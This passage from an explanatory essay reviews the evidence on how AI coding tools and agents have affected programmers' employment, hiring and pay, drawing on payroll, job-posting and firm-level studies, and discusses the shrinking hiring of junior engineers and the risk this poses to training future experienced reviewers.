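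The guarantee covers workers as a group, not any particular skill. In the earlier example of a programmer on $50 an hour, $25 was what any office worker would earn and the rest was a premium for programming skills. A programmer who lost the premium could still earn $25 in an office, unless AI had taken over office work too. In that case, the work left might be the kind Jones and Tonetti expect people to do for decades yet, such as rewiring old buildings, running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient at night. Former programmers would need time to learn most of these jobs and would be competing for them with other former office workers.

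## What has happened to programmers' jobs and pay

US employers had 1,687,890 software developers on their payrolls in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Their average pay was $148,100 a year, more than twice the average for all jobs.

### Jobs and pay in the official figures

| Occupation, May 2025 | Jobs | Average yearly pay | Wage bill |
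|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion |
| Software testers | 186,740 | $111,490 | $21 billion |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | $105,170 | $10 billion |
| Web developers | 70,190 | $98,770 | $7 billion |

These are the best figures on the size of the profession, but they lag behind changes. The Bureau estimates each occupation's share of jobs from six rounds of survey answers, the earliest from November 2022. If employers had cut programmers' share of jobs by 30% just before the last round, the estimate would have fallen by only about 5%. The survey also leaves out the self-employed.

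In a separate survey of households, the number of full-time computer programmers fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, then rose to 352,000 in 2025 (*Employed full time*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database). That is almost four times the employers' count, probably because many people call themselves programmers while their employers class them as developers. The group is small enough that chance can move the figures from year to year, but the 2025 figure is still 9% below the 2021 figure.

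Pay has held up better. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that advertised pay for software developers rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, about as much as in the labour market as a whole. This figure is not adjusted for inflation and covers only the pay offered to new recruits.

### Advertisements and hires

Job advertisements react faster than payrolls. Software had the biggest boom and bust of any field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Advertisements on Indeed more than doubled from February 2020 to their peak in 2022. By early February 2025 they had fallen to 66% of their February 2020 level, and by 1 May 2026 they had risen to 72%, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*.

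Indeed Hiring Lab dates the recovery from the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025. From then until June 2026, software postings rose almost 15% while all postings fell 7%. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase in the year to May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software postings now mention AI. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed to the recovery, but occupations whose postings had fallen furthest since 2022 also tended to recover most, which could happen without AI. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall had returned to theirs.

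More recent figures from technology companies are less encouraging. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, counted open engineering roles at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. The number grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025 but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and it was lower in November than in March. The number of software engineers hired by US companies has fallen every year since its 2022 peak, from 239,000 to about 113,000 in the year to April 2026.

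Since January 2024, openings for engineers have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to recruit. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, so the recovery in postings may overstate the recovery in demand.

Fewer hires don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. If 14 of a firm's 100 engineers leave each year, it has to hire 14 to stay the same size. If engineers become nervous about moving and only 7 leave, the firm can halve its hiring without losing any jobs.

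Product managers, who decide what a product should do, have fared better than engineers. Openings for them have grown 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers, and their share of hires in the main product jobs rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. One would expect this if easier coding made deciding what to build the scarcer skill, although the number of product managers hired has not grown either.

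The recovery in job advertisements extends beyond the US. Hiring Lab found that software's share of all postings was rising in most of the large rich economies it tracks, though not in Germany or France. According to a summary in *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found little effect of generative AI on workers' pay and employment in Danish records. The Danish study is not specific to programmers, and it came out before the agents of 2026.

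### What each horn of the dilemma predicts

If the first horn were right, the tools would save no labour, and programmers' jobs and pay would develop much as they would have without AI, except where employers cut staff in the hope of savings that never came. If the second horn already applied, employers would be dismissing programmers in large numbers, and pay would be falling towards the cost of AI. Both changes would be fastest at the companies that trust agents most.

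The totals don't fit the second prediction, since advertised pay has kept up with everyone else's and the number of developers hasn't collapsed. They also fit the first prediction less well than they seem to, because hiring has halved. The middle range, in which AI takes over some of the hours and extra demand makes up for most of them, would produce slow growth in jobs and steady pay. An ordinary slump after a hiring boom would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect. To separate these explanations, economists need an estimate of what would have happened to programmers without AI.

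### How Crane and Soto measured the slowdown

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, built such an estimate from monthly household data up to early 2026. They defined "coders" as people in the occupations where programming matters most, about 3.7% of US workers. Most are software developers or have other computing jobs, such as database administration, but the group also includes statisticians and astronomers.

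The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown could reflect slower growth in the industries that employ them. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same share of coders among its staff. For example, if 60% of coders work in IT services and 40% in banking, and other jobs grow by 5% in IT services and not at all in banking, the number of coders should grow by 3%. If it grows by only 1%, something that didn't affect their colleagues has reduced the growth in coders' jobs by 2 percentage points.

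| | All industries | Industries where over 10% of staff are coders | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in coders before ChatGPT | 4.9% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Yearly growth in coders after ChatGPT | 1.0% | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Slowdown, in percentage points | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Slowdown after allowing for industry growth | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

In the industries that employ the most coders, industry-wide weakness explains a little under half of the slowdown in coding job growth. Across the whole economy it explains much less, leaving a gap of about 3 percentage points a year unexplained. Over three years, that gap amounts to roughly 500,000 coding jobs that would otherwise have existed.

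Crane and Soto don't regard this estimate as a count of jobs that AI destroyed. Many of the missing coders probably found other work, some of it in management jobs that now involve programming, and the estimate leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere in the economy. The slowdown could also come from employers who froze hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not it was doing any yet. Crane and Soto found no matching break in coders' average wages, but if firms hired fewer beginners, the remaining workforce would be more experienced, and that could hide a fall in pay at each level of experience.

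Crane and Soto tested the method on bank tellers, who lost much of their work to cash machines while banks were growing, and it correctly found a shock specific to tellers. They also repeated the analysis for the fifth of workers whose jobs overlap least with what people ask Claude to do. In most versions, that group's growth didn't slow significantly. When they left out 2022 and 2023, it slowed by about 1 percentage point, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

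The timing is less convincing. The gap between coders and the comparison became large only in mid-2024, which could mean that employers waited for the models to improve. But a formal test for sudden changes in the series found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test confused the end of the pandemic with the arrival of AI, and their sample is too small to settle the matter. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

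### What else could have slowed coder jobs

The comparison controls for anything that affects a whole industry equally, but several things in 2022 may have hit coders harder than their colleagues, and it can't control for those.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. When borrowing becomes more expensive, a bank may cancel its new app but keep its branches open, which would reduce the share of coders on its staff even if AI had no effect.

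Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. CIO Dive reports that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes the slowdown in technology hiring partly to overstaffing in the boom after the pandemic and more recently to AI adoption. Crane and Soto's figures support the overstaffing explanation for the industries that rely on coders. Jobs there grew unusually fast until 2022 and then stalled, and by mid-2025 growth since 2020 was about what the pre-pandemic trend would predict. If companies overhired coders in particular, the correction would produce a gap specific to coders.

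US tax rules also changed in 2022, when a 2017 law began requiring companies to spread the cost of domestic research over five years instead of deducting it at once. The law generally treats developers' salaries as research. Suppose a small company earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers. If it can deduct only a fifth of that cost in the first year, it owes tax on $800,000 even though it made no profit. The rule therefore made coders more expensive to employ than other staff on the same salary. Studies disagree about how much it reduced research spending, and the slowdown is nearly as large in industries that employ few coders, where the rule probably mattered less.

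Offshoring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* explains that when textile production moved abroad, whole factories closed, and Crane and Soto's method correctly attributed the loss of seamstresses' jobs to the industry's decline. But a US insurer that moves its programmers to India keeps the rest of its American staff, so under this method the lost jobs look the same as jobs replaced by AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found that eight emerging economies accounted for 28% of the world's technology job postings in October 2025, up from 16% in early 2020. Around 40% of US coders work for contractors that write software or run computer systems for other companies, which is the kind of work that is easiest to buy from abroad.

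Narayanan and Kapoor add in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that the method can't measure self-employment. If programmers leave companies to sell their own software, which agents have made much easier, the count loses their old jobs and may not include their new work.

Most of these explanations would mean the 3-point gap overstates AI's effect. But if AI led software companies to hire fewer people of every kind, the gap would miss that part of the effect, because the comparison removes industry-wide trends. On balance the true effect is probably smaller than 3 points, and the first horn's prediction of no effect is still barely compatible with the data.

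### Share prices as a measure of exposure to agents

The strongest evidence on agents specifically compares companies instead of occupations. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) matched 34.8 million US job postings to 1,784 publicly traded companies. They had no direct data on which companies used agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price.

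They began with OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Models handle text in small pieces called tokens, and Borri and colleagues counted a response's tokens as agentic if the model ended it by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or edit a file. The weekly growth in agentic tokens shows when the use of agents was speeding up. For each company, they then fitted the equation

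r = α + βF + mR + ε

over 26 weeks, where r is the return on the company's shares, F is the growth in agentic tokens, R is the return on the whole stock market and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The slope β is the company's exposure. It is high if the shares tend to beat the market in weeks when the use of agents grows unusually fast, and negative if they tend to lag behind. Health companies had the most negative exposure of any industry. Their shares lost about 0.47% in a week when growth in agent use was one standard deviation higher than usual.

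A high β therefore means that investors seem to expect a company to benefit from agents, but the company may not be using them. To check whether companies with higher exposure also use agents, Borri and colleagues searched their later reports to investors. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents, compared with an average likelihood of 5.5%.

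One study used the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 as a natural experiment. It fixed each company's exposure at its level three days before the release and compared the company's job postings over the following months with those from July to September. Before the release, exposure had no significant relation to growth in postings. In the six months afterwards, one standard deviation more exposure went with 4.73% lower growth. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in exposure between an average company and one more exposed than five sixths of the others. The average company in the sample posted 334 jobs a month, so the lower growth amounts to about 16 fewer postings a month.

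The decline was mainly in jobs below senior level, and advertised pay did not fall. Postings that asked for AI skills hardly changed, while those that didn't mention them grew 5.23% more slowly.

The estimate covers all occupations, so it is weak evidence about programmers. The relation was strongest among health companies, where a separate analysis found 7.5% lower growth in postings per standard deviation. Measures of how much of a company's work AI could do were weak predictors of its postings, and a company full of programmers would score high on those measures. The gap narrowed to 3.28% when Borri and colleagues compared postings for the same occupation at different companies.

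Share prices also reflect much besides AI. Investors may bid up companies they expect to cut costs, and those companies would then advertise fewer jobs whether or not agents did any of the work. The weeks when agent use surged may have coincided with news about interest rates or tariffs that moved some industries more than others. Consumer durables and telecoms had the highest exposure, which is strange if the measure mainly reflects the use of agents. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, so some of the swings in F probably reflect customers changing services. The release came two days before a six-week shutdown of the US government. The shutdown would distort the result only if it hurt exposed companies more than others, but the study doesn't rule that out.

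In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve Board economists Liu and Webber (2026) looked for the same pattern in the same database of postings and did not find it. They measured adoption using a large Census Bureau survey of businesses and whether a company's own advertisements had asked for AI skills. From September 2023 to November 2025, neither industries nor companies that adopted more AI went on to post fewer jobs. Taken at face value, the company figures imply that AI raised postings by about 0.1% in 2025, which is practically zero.

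Both studies can be right. Liu and Webber's data stop in November 2025, two months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, and agentic tokens grew from 12% of OpenRouter's traffic that month to 77% in September 2026. Liu and Webber also counted each company's postings in total, so a rise in advertisements for salespeople could hide a fall in advertisements for programmers. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant loss of jobs after the firms they studied adopted agents.

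### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Announcements of mass layoffs look like examples of the dilemma's second horn. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut 4,000 jobs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made it possible to work in smaller teams. In April the social media company Snap laid off about 1,000 people, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason in a memo. In May the press linked 3,000 job cuts at the software company Intuit to its new deals with AI companies.

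Narayanan and Kapoor looked into all three and found other explanations. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who resigned from the company reported very limited productivity gains from AI. Snap had lost money every year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had been demanding savings. Snap also cut 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI would be expected to affect programmers across the company. Intuit's chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with the cuts there.

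Narayanan and Kapoor found financial pressure in every story they examined of layoffs blamed on AI, and they call such explanations "AI washing". They were arguing for a thesis, and AI may also have been a reason, since a company short of money is likely to look for work that a cheap tool could do. Still, companies have a motive to prefer the AI explanation. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble.

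A survey of more than 1,000 executives, published by Harvard Business Review in January 2026, helps explain how layoffs can happen before the technology is ready. Of those surveyed, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. The cuts made in anticipation are real losses for the people affected, but they are evidence of what executives believe about the tools, not of what the tools can do. If the first horn of the dilemma is right, those companies will have to rehire.

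New York's records show even less evidence of AI replacing workers. In March 2025 the state added a box to its layoff notices for companies to tick if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 workers, or about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 laid off across all companies. Companies that credit AI when talking to investors may prefer not to on a government form, so the true share is probably higher, but it would have to be far higher to amount to mass replacement.

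Most of the effect doesn't show up as layoffs, because employers can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. This avoids severance pay and keeps the staff who know the systems. If 10% of a company's programmers leave each year and it replaces half of them, it has 14% fewer after three years without dismissing anybody. That fits both the fall in hiring and the slow growth that Crane and Soto measured.

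### Employment inside Anthropic

Anthropic already delegates much of its work to agents, so the effects of the dilemma's second horn should appear there early. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used the company's records to study these effects in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by a person.

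People were still the limit on what the agents could achieve. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so staff built tools to monitor the agents instead. Employees spent about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Hiring managers came to value judgement and independence more and technical knowledge less.

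Anthropic reduced its demand for junior staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that their share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and their share of the technical workforce from 21% to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. This is the clearest case of an employer saying that agents already in use have reduced its hiring. AI is unlikely to be a cover for financial trouble here, since the company was growing extremely fast.

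But Anthropic kept adding technical jobs. The company tripled in size in a year and hired more technical staff than before. If its technical workforce also tripled, say from 100 people to 300, a fall in the junior share from 21% to 14% would still mean an increase from 21 juniors to 42.

Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, notes that outside researchers doubt the report's motives and framing. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its agents as transforming work. The larger problem is that few employers' sales grow as fast as Anthropic's. An ordinary company with 100 technical staff and no growth would go from 21 juniors to 14 if it made the same change.

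## Why beginners and experienced programmers fare differently

Teams have programmers at different stages of their careers, and a tool can take over one person's tasks while making another person's time more valuable. The dilemma leaves out this difference because it is framed around a single "programmer".

Suppose an experienced engineer who earns $100 an hour wants a small feature built. A beginner who earns $50 an hour would need ten hours, plus an hour of the engineer's time to explain the task and another to review the result, so the feature would cost $700. An agent would use $20 of computing, but the engineer would need an hour to instruct it and two hours to review its work, for a total of $320. To match that, the beginner would have to accept $12 an hour.

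This agent isn't reliable enough to trust, and checking its work takes twice as long as checking a colleague's. It still replaces the beginner, because the experienced engineer does the checking. Each feature now takes three hours of the engineer's time instead of two, so the firm needs 50% more of that time to build the same number of features.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of such a split comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. It follows a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over. Software developers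 are in the most exposed group.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the same exposed jobs rose by about 10%.

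Employment of young software developers has fallen by a similar amount. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate the fall at 20% since late 2022. The October update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* still shows a large fall for developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls for the next-youngest groups, and growth for everyone older.

Employers did this by hiring fewer young people. Departures also fell, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. An age group shrinks quickly when hiring slows, because its members keep growing out of it. Suppose a firm has 40 developers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and replaces the ten who turn 26 each year with ten new 22-year-olds. If it starts hiring only eight a year, it will have 32 after four years, 20% fewer, without dismissing anybody.

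Base pay has hardly changed in response to AI, and young recruits' starting pay is not clearly related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in software. Still, beginners seem to have lost job openings much more than pay.

### Whether AI caused the fall

A firm that employs many young people in exposed jobs might have cut all of its hiring for some unrelated reason. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm in the same month. They modelled the number of young workers in firm f, exposure group q and month t as

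exp(α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt)

where α is the firm's usual number in that group and β is anything that affects the whole firm in that month, such as a hiring freeze. What remains, γ, is the change in an exposed group compared with the least exposed one. By June 2026 it amounted to a fall of about 7% in the most exposed group and about 10% in the next.

Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16% for this comparison. The estimates shrank after the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. They concede that the firm-level results have become sensitive to such choices. When they kept only firms with at least 50 workers in each exposure group, the fall in the most exposed group was no longer statistically significant. The control may also remove some of AI's effect, since a firm might freeze all hiring because of AI.

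Critics also object that the fall began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when coding tools could do little more than autocomplete. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted much of this in their February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). With the firm-level control, the gap becomes significant only in 2024, and they think other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall, including among young developers. Even 2024 was too early for capable agents. If AI was responsible, either autocomplete and chatbots were enough to make beginners less useful, or employers were acting on what they expected from later tools.

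Interest rates are the most popular rival explanation. The researchers answer that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. They also estimated the gap between the most and least exposed groups while allowing for several rival explanations:

| What the estimate allows for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
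| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8, too imprecise to rule out zero |

The answer on interest rates is weaker than the table suggests. The sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. Controlling for education reduces the gap most, but that result is hard to interpret. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

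Pandemic hiring explains some of the fall. Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed jobs, and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the boom, which was complete by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The gap hardly changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, which is good evidence that a slump in technology doesn't explain the whole pattern. But because that test excludes programmers, it can't show what caused the fall among them. Overhiring could still explain much of the fall among young developers, even if it explains little of the fall among young accountants.

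ADP's clients aren't typical employers either. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in ADP's payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points. The causes remain unclear, but the gap has kept growing, and Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that "it's not going away."

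### Hiring after firms bought GitHub Copilot

Comparing firms that bought a coding tool with firms that didn't can be badly misleading, even though it seems a more direct test. Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) shows this for GitHub Copilot. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at firms that eventually bought Copilot fell by about 10% compared with other firms, while their technical workforce grew by 6.7%. Both figures mostly reflect the buyers' hiring spree in 2021, so neither is good evidence that AI destroys or creates jobs.

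Raymond and Dillon got around this problem by using the review dates in companies' GitHub contracts. Large companies store their code on GitHub under contracts that are reviewed regularly, and they had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Adding Copilot takes less effort during a review because the legal, security and purchasing staff are already dealing with GitHub. A firm with a review in March therefore had an earlier chance to buy than a firm with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. The study covers 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of US programmers, up to June 2025.

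A year after the review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, hiring fell by about 34% at the roughly one firm in five whose decision the review changed (in logarithms, −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41). The quarterly estimate is a 29% fall, with an interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. Departures didn't rise noticeably.

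The difference between junior and experienced staff is clearer than the overall effect on hiring. Among firms that bought Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while the researchers detected no fall for experienced ones. Firms cut junior hiring in roles that are mostly coding, but junior hiring in areas such as security and systems engineering held up. Neither junior status nor the amount of coding in a role predicted a fall on its own. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits went into coding-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption reduces this to 52%.

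Firms became choosier about experienced software engineers but didn't hire more of them. New recruits to these posts were about 1.3 years further out from their first degree, and the share with a postgraduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. External hiring fell by about 13%, while internal appointments held steady.

Raymond and Dillon's preferred explanation resembles the example of the $320 feature. A junior's coding comes in separate pieces that somebody else can specify, hand over and check. An experienced engineer's coding is hard to separate from designing the system and being responsible for it, so a firm can't easily buy the coding alone. This would explain why recent hires gained most from autocomplete in the trials at three large firms, yet companies that bought such a tool recruited fewer of them.

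Some checks support the study's design. Hiring of accountants at the same firms didn't fall after the review, so a general freeze on office jobs is unlikely to explain the result. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring. Technical hiring didn't move to India, though that estimate is very rough.

Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, but Raymond and Dillon attribute only 10% to 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on how far they extend the result to other buyers of Copilot. The firms are also unusual: on average, they are 47 years old and have more than 8,000 employees. Smaller firms might respond to cheaper code by taking on more work and hiring more beginners. In those years, Copilot completed code and answered questions, and managers may have cut junior posts because of what they expected from it. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns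 GitHub.

### Getting a first job

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) find a similar result in résumés and job advertisements, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Employers also dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs. Comparing adopters with other firms has the weakness that Raymond and Dillon describe, but a hiring spree in 2021 doesn't explain why employers rewrote junior jobs in particular.

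Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) find the same age pattern in Denmark, but it is unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. This weakens the case that AI is the cause. Encouragement is a loose measure of use, though, because employees may use the tools without it.

In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, analysed the US government's monthly household survey. Among people aged 20 to 24 who had just entered the labour market, the chance of finding work within a month in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell by more than 3 percentage points between November 2023 and September 2025. Young people already in such jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed.

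The most exposed third includes secretaries, shop supervisors and customer service staff, so the result isn't specific to software. But it suggests why trouble among young programmers is hard to see in unemployment figures. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who never gets a programming job and last worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker. Even if all the missing jobs had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

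Job advertisements show that demand moved toward senior programmers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 71% of the increase in US software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. The fall in postings that Borri and colleagues linked to agents was also mainly in roles below senior level.

### The training problem

Firms used to train programmers largely as a by-product of getting routine code written. Beginners wrote the code, experienced colleagues corrected it, and after a few years the beginners had learnt the trade. If an agent writes the routine code for less, giving that work to beginners makes financial sense only if the training is worth the extra cost. In the example at the start, the beginner costs $380 more per feature than the agent, or $76,000 more over a year of 200 features, if the beginner gets no faster.

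But somebody still has to check the agent's work, and the people who do that well were once beginners. A weak reviewer takes longer and misses more mistakes. If firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of good reviewers.

A shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 100 senior engineers, each of whom spent five years as a junior and will spend 30 as a senior. About 3.3 juniors have to become senior each year to keep the number steady. If firms permanently cut junior hiring by 40%, the number of senior engineers stays at 100 for five years, falls to about 93 after ten, and settles at 60 after 35. Once managers noticed the shortage, they would need another five years to train new senior engineers.

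Beginners who do get hired may also learn less. In a randomised study at Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete short tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant, and they finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz straight afterwards on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill that reviewers of AI code need most.

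Participants who asked the assistant to explain things, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored about as well as those without it, while those who handed over the whole task learnt little. The study was small, covered one library, and tested people within minutes of finishing. The assistant was a chatbot in a side panel, and an autonomous agent might give people even less to learn from. The result fits the trial with computer science students, in which those who had used an agent knew less about their own code. It also runs against Anthropic's commercial interest. Neither study followed participants long enough to show whether those who learn less in this way become worse engineers after several years.

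### Why a single firm may not pay for training

Every software company would benefit from a good supply of experienced engineers, but each would prefer others to pay for training them. Suppose a firm spends $76,000 a year for two years on training a beginner, who then has skills worth $200,000 a year to any employer. If the firm pays less than that, a competitor that spent nothing on training can hire the engineer away. If the firm pays the full $200,000, it never recovers the $152,000. A firm that hires only experienced engineers does better, as long as some are still available.

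Economists usually reply that trainees can pay for their own training by accepting lower wages while they learn. That was easier when a beginner's code was worth more. Few graduates with student loans could afford to work for $12 an hour. Firms could instead require trainees to stay for several years, but this would make it harder for them to move to the jobs where they are most useful. Governments could also share the cost. Britain charges large employers 0.5% of their payroll and lets them spend the money on apprenticeships.

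The argument is strongest when skills are equally useful at every firm, and in software they often aren't. Much of what an engineer learns concerns one company's systems, and a competitor won't pay for that knowledge. Raymond and Dillon found that firms kept filling senior posts internally while recruiting fewer experienced people from outside, which suggests that company-specific knowledge still matters and may matter more with AI. If so, a firm that trains its own staff recovers some of the cost.

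Some companies plan to hire more beginners. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US that year. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, argued that companies that stop hiring beginners will later have to pay more to recruit from competitors. IBM also rewrote the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. Cloudflare, an internet company, aimed to hire up to 1,111 interns in 2026. These are announcements, and interns are temporary, but IBM's change resembles the shift the Copilot study found from coding-heavy junior posts to other technical ones. Anthropic, which is growing fast, may also have more junior engineers than before.

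How much the training problem matters depends on how long companies will need people to check AI's work. If models can do the whole job by the early 2030s, companies in 2040 won't need the engineers who were never trained. If the middle capability level lasts for decades, firms that save money now by hiring fewer beginners are reducing the supply of skilled engineers they will need later. Engineers who already have experience would then become scarcer, and their pay would probably rise.

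### Whether the line moves up

The line between programmers who lose work to AI and those who gain from it currently seems to fall somewhere below the senior level, but it may move up as models improve. The Copilot of 2023 could write a function, and it affected people whose main job was writing functions. Agents can now complete tasks that take a person a week, the kind of work firms give to engineers with several years' experience. Raymond and Dillon think agents could extend the effect to more experienced programmers.

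The line between work that AI can take over and work that still needs programmers could also settle at judgement and accountability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish book knowledge from knowledge gained through practice. Occupations that depend more on book knowledge have seen slower job growth for young workers, and those that depend more on practice have seen faster job growth for older workers. When the researchers control for education, only the result for older workers holds. If practical knowledge protects people, the line should stop moving where the work depends mostly on having seen systems fail before.

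The Stanford dashboard already shows faint signs of the same gap for workers up to the age of 34, but headcounts by age can't show whether the gap is spreading to more experienced workers. A developer who was 25 when ChatGPT came out is now about 29. Firms have hired fewer beginners since then, and as those beginners grow older, the number of developers in their late twenties would fall even if firms treated that age group exactly as before.

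Data on hiring by years of experience would be more informative. Raymond and Dillon's method could provide it, because companies review their contracts repeatedly and use the reviews to buy newer products. Claude Code and Cursor launched their versions for large companies in August and October 2025, after the study's data end. If the experience level below which AI tools reduce hiring is rising, firms that had an early chance to buy agents should be hiring fewer engineers with five to ten years' experience, a group whose hiring Copilot left roughly unchanged. If that level has settled, hiring of these engineers should hold steady while junior hiring stays low, and experienced engineers' pay should rise as fewer juniors advance to their level.

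So far firms have mostly stopped recruiting beginners and kept the staff they had, which makes sense if those people still check the agents' work. If profitable firms began dismissing more experienced engineers, that would suggest the firms no longer need them to check it. Age and job title are rough measures of skill, since some 23-year-olds are good at specifying what code should do and checking it, and some engineers with 15 years' experience have mostly written routine code. GitHub records who reviewed each change, and linking those records to payrolls would show whether firms are keeping the people with experience or the people who do the checking.
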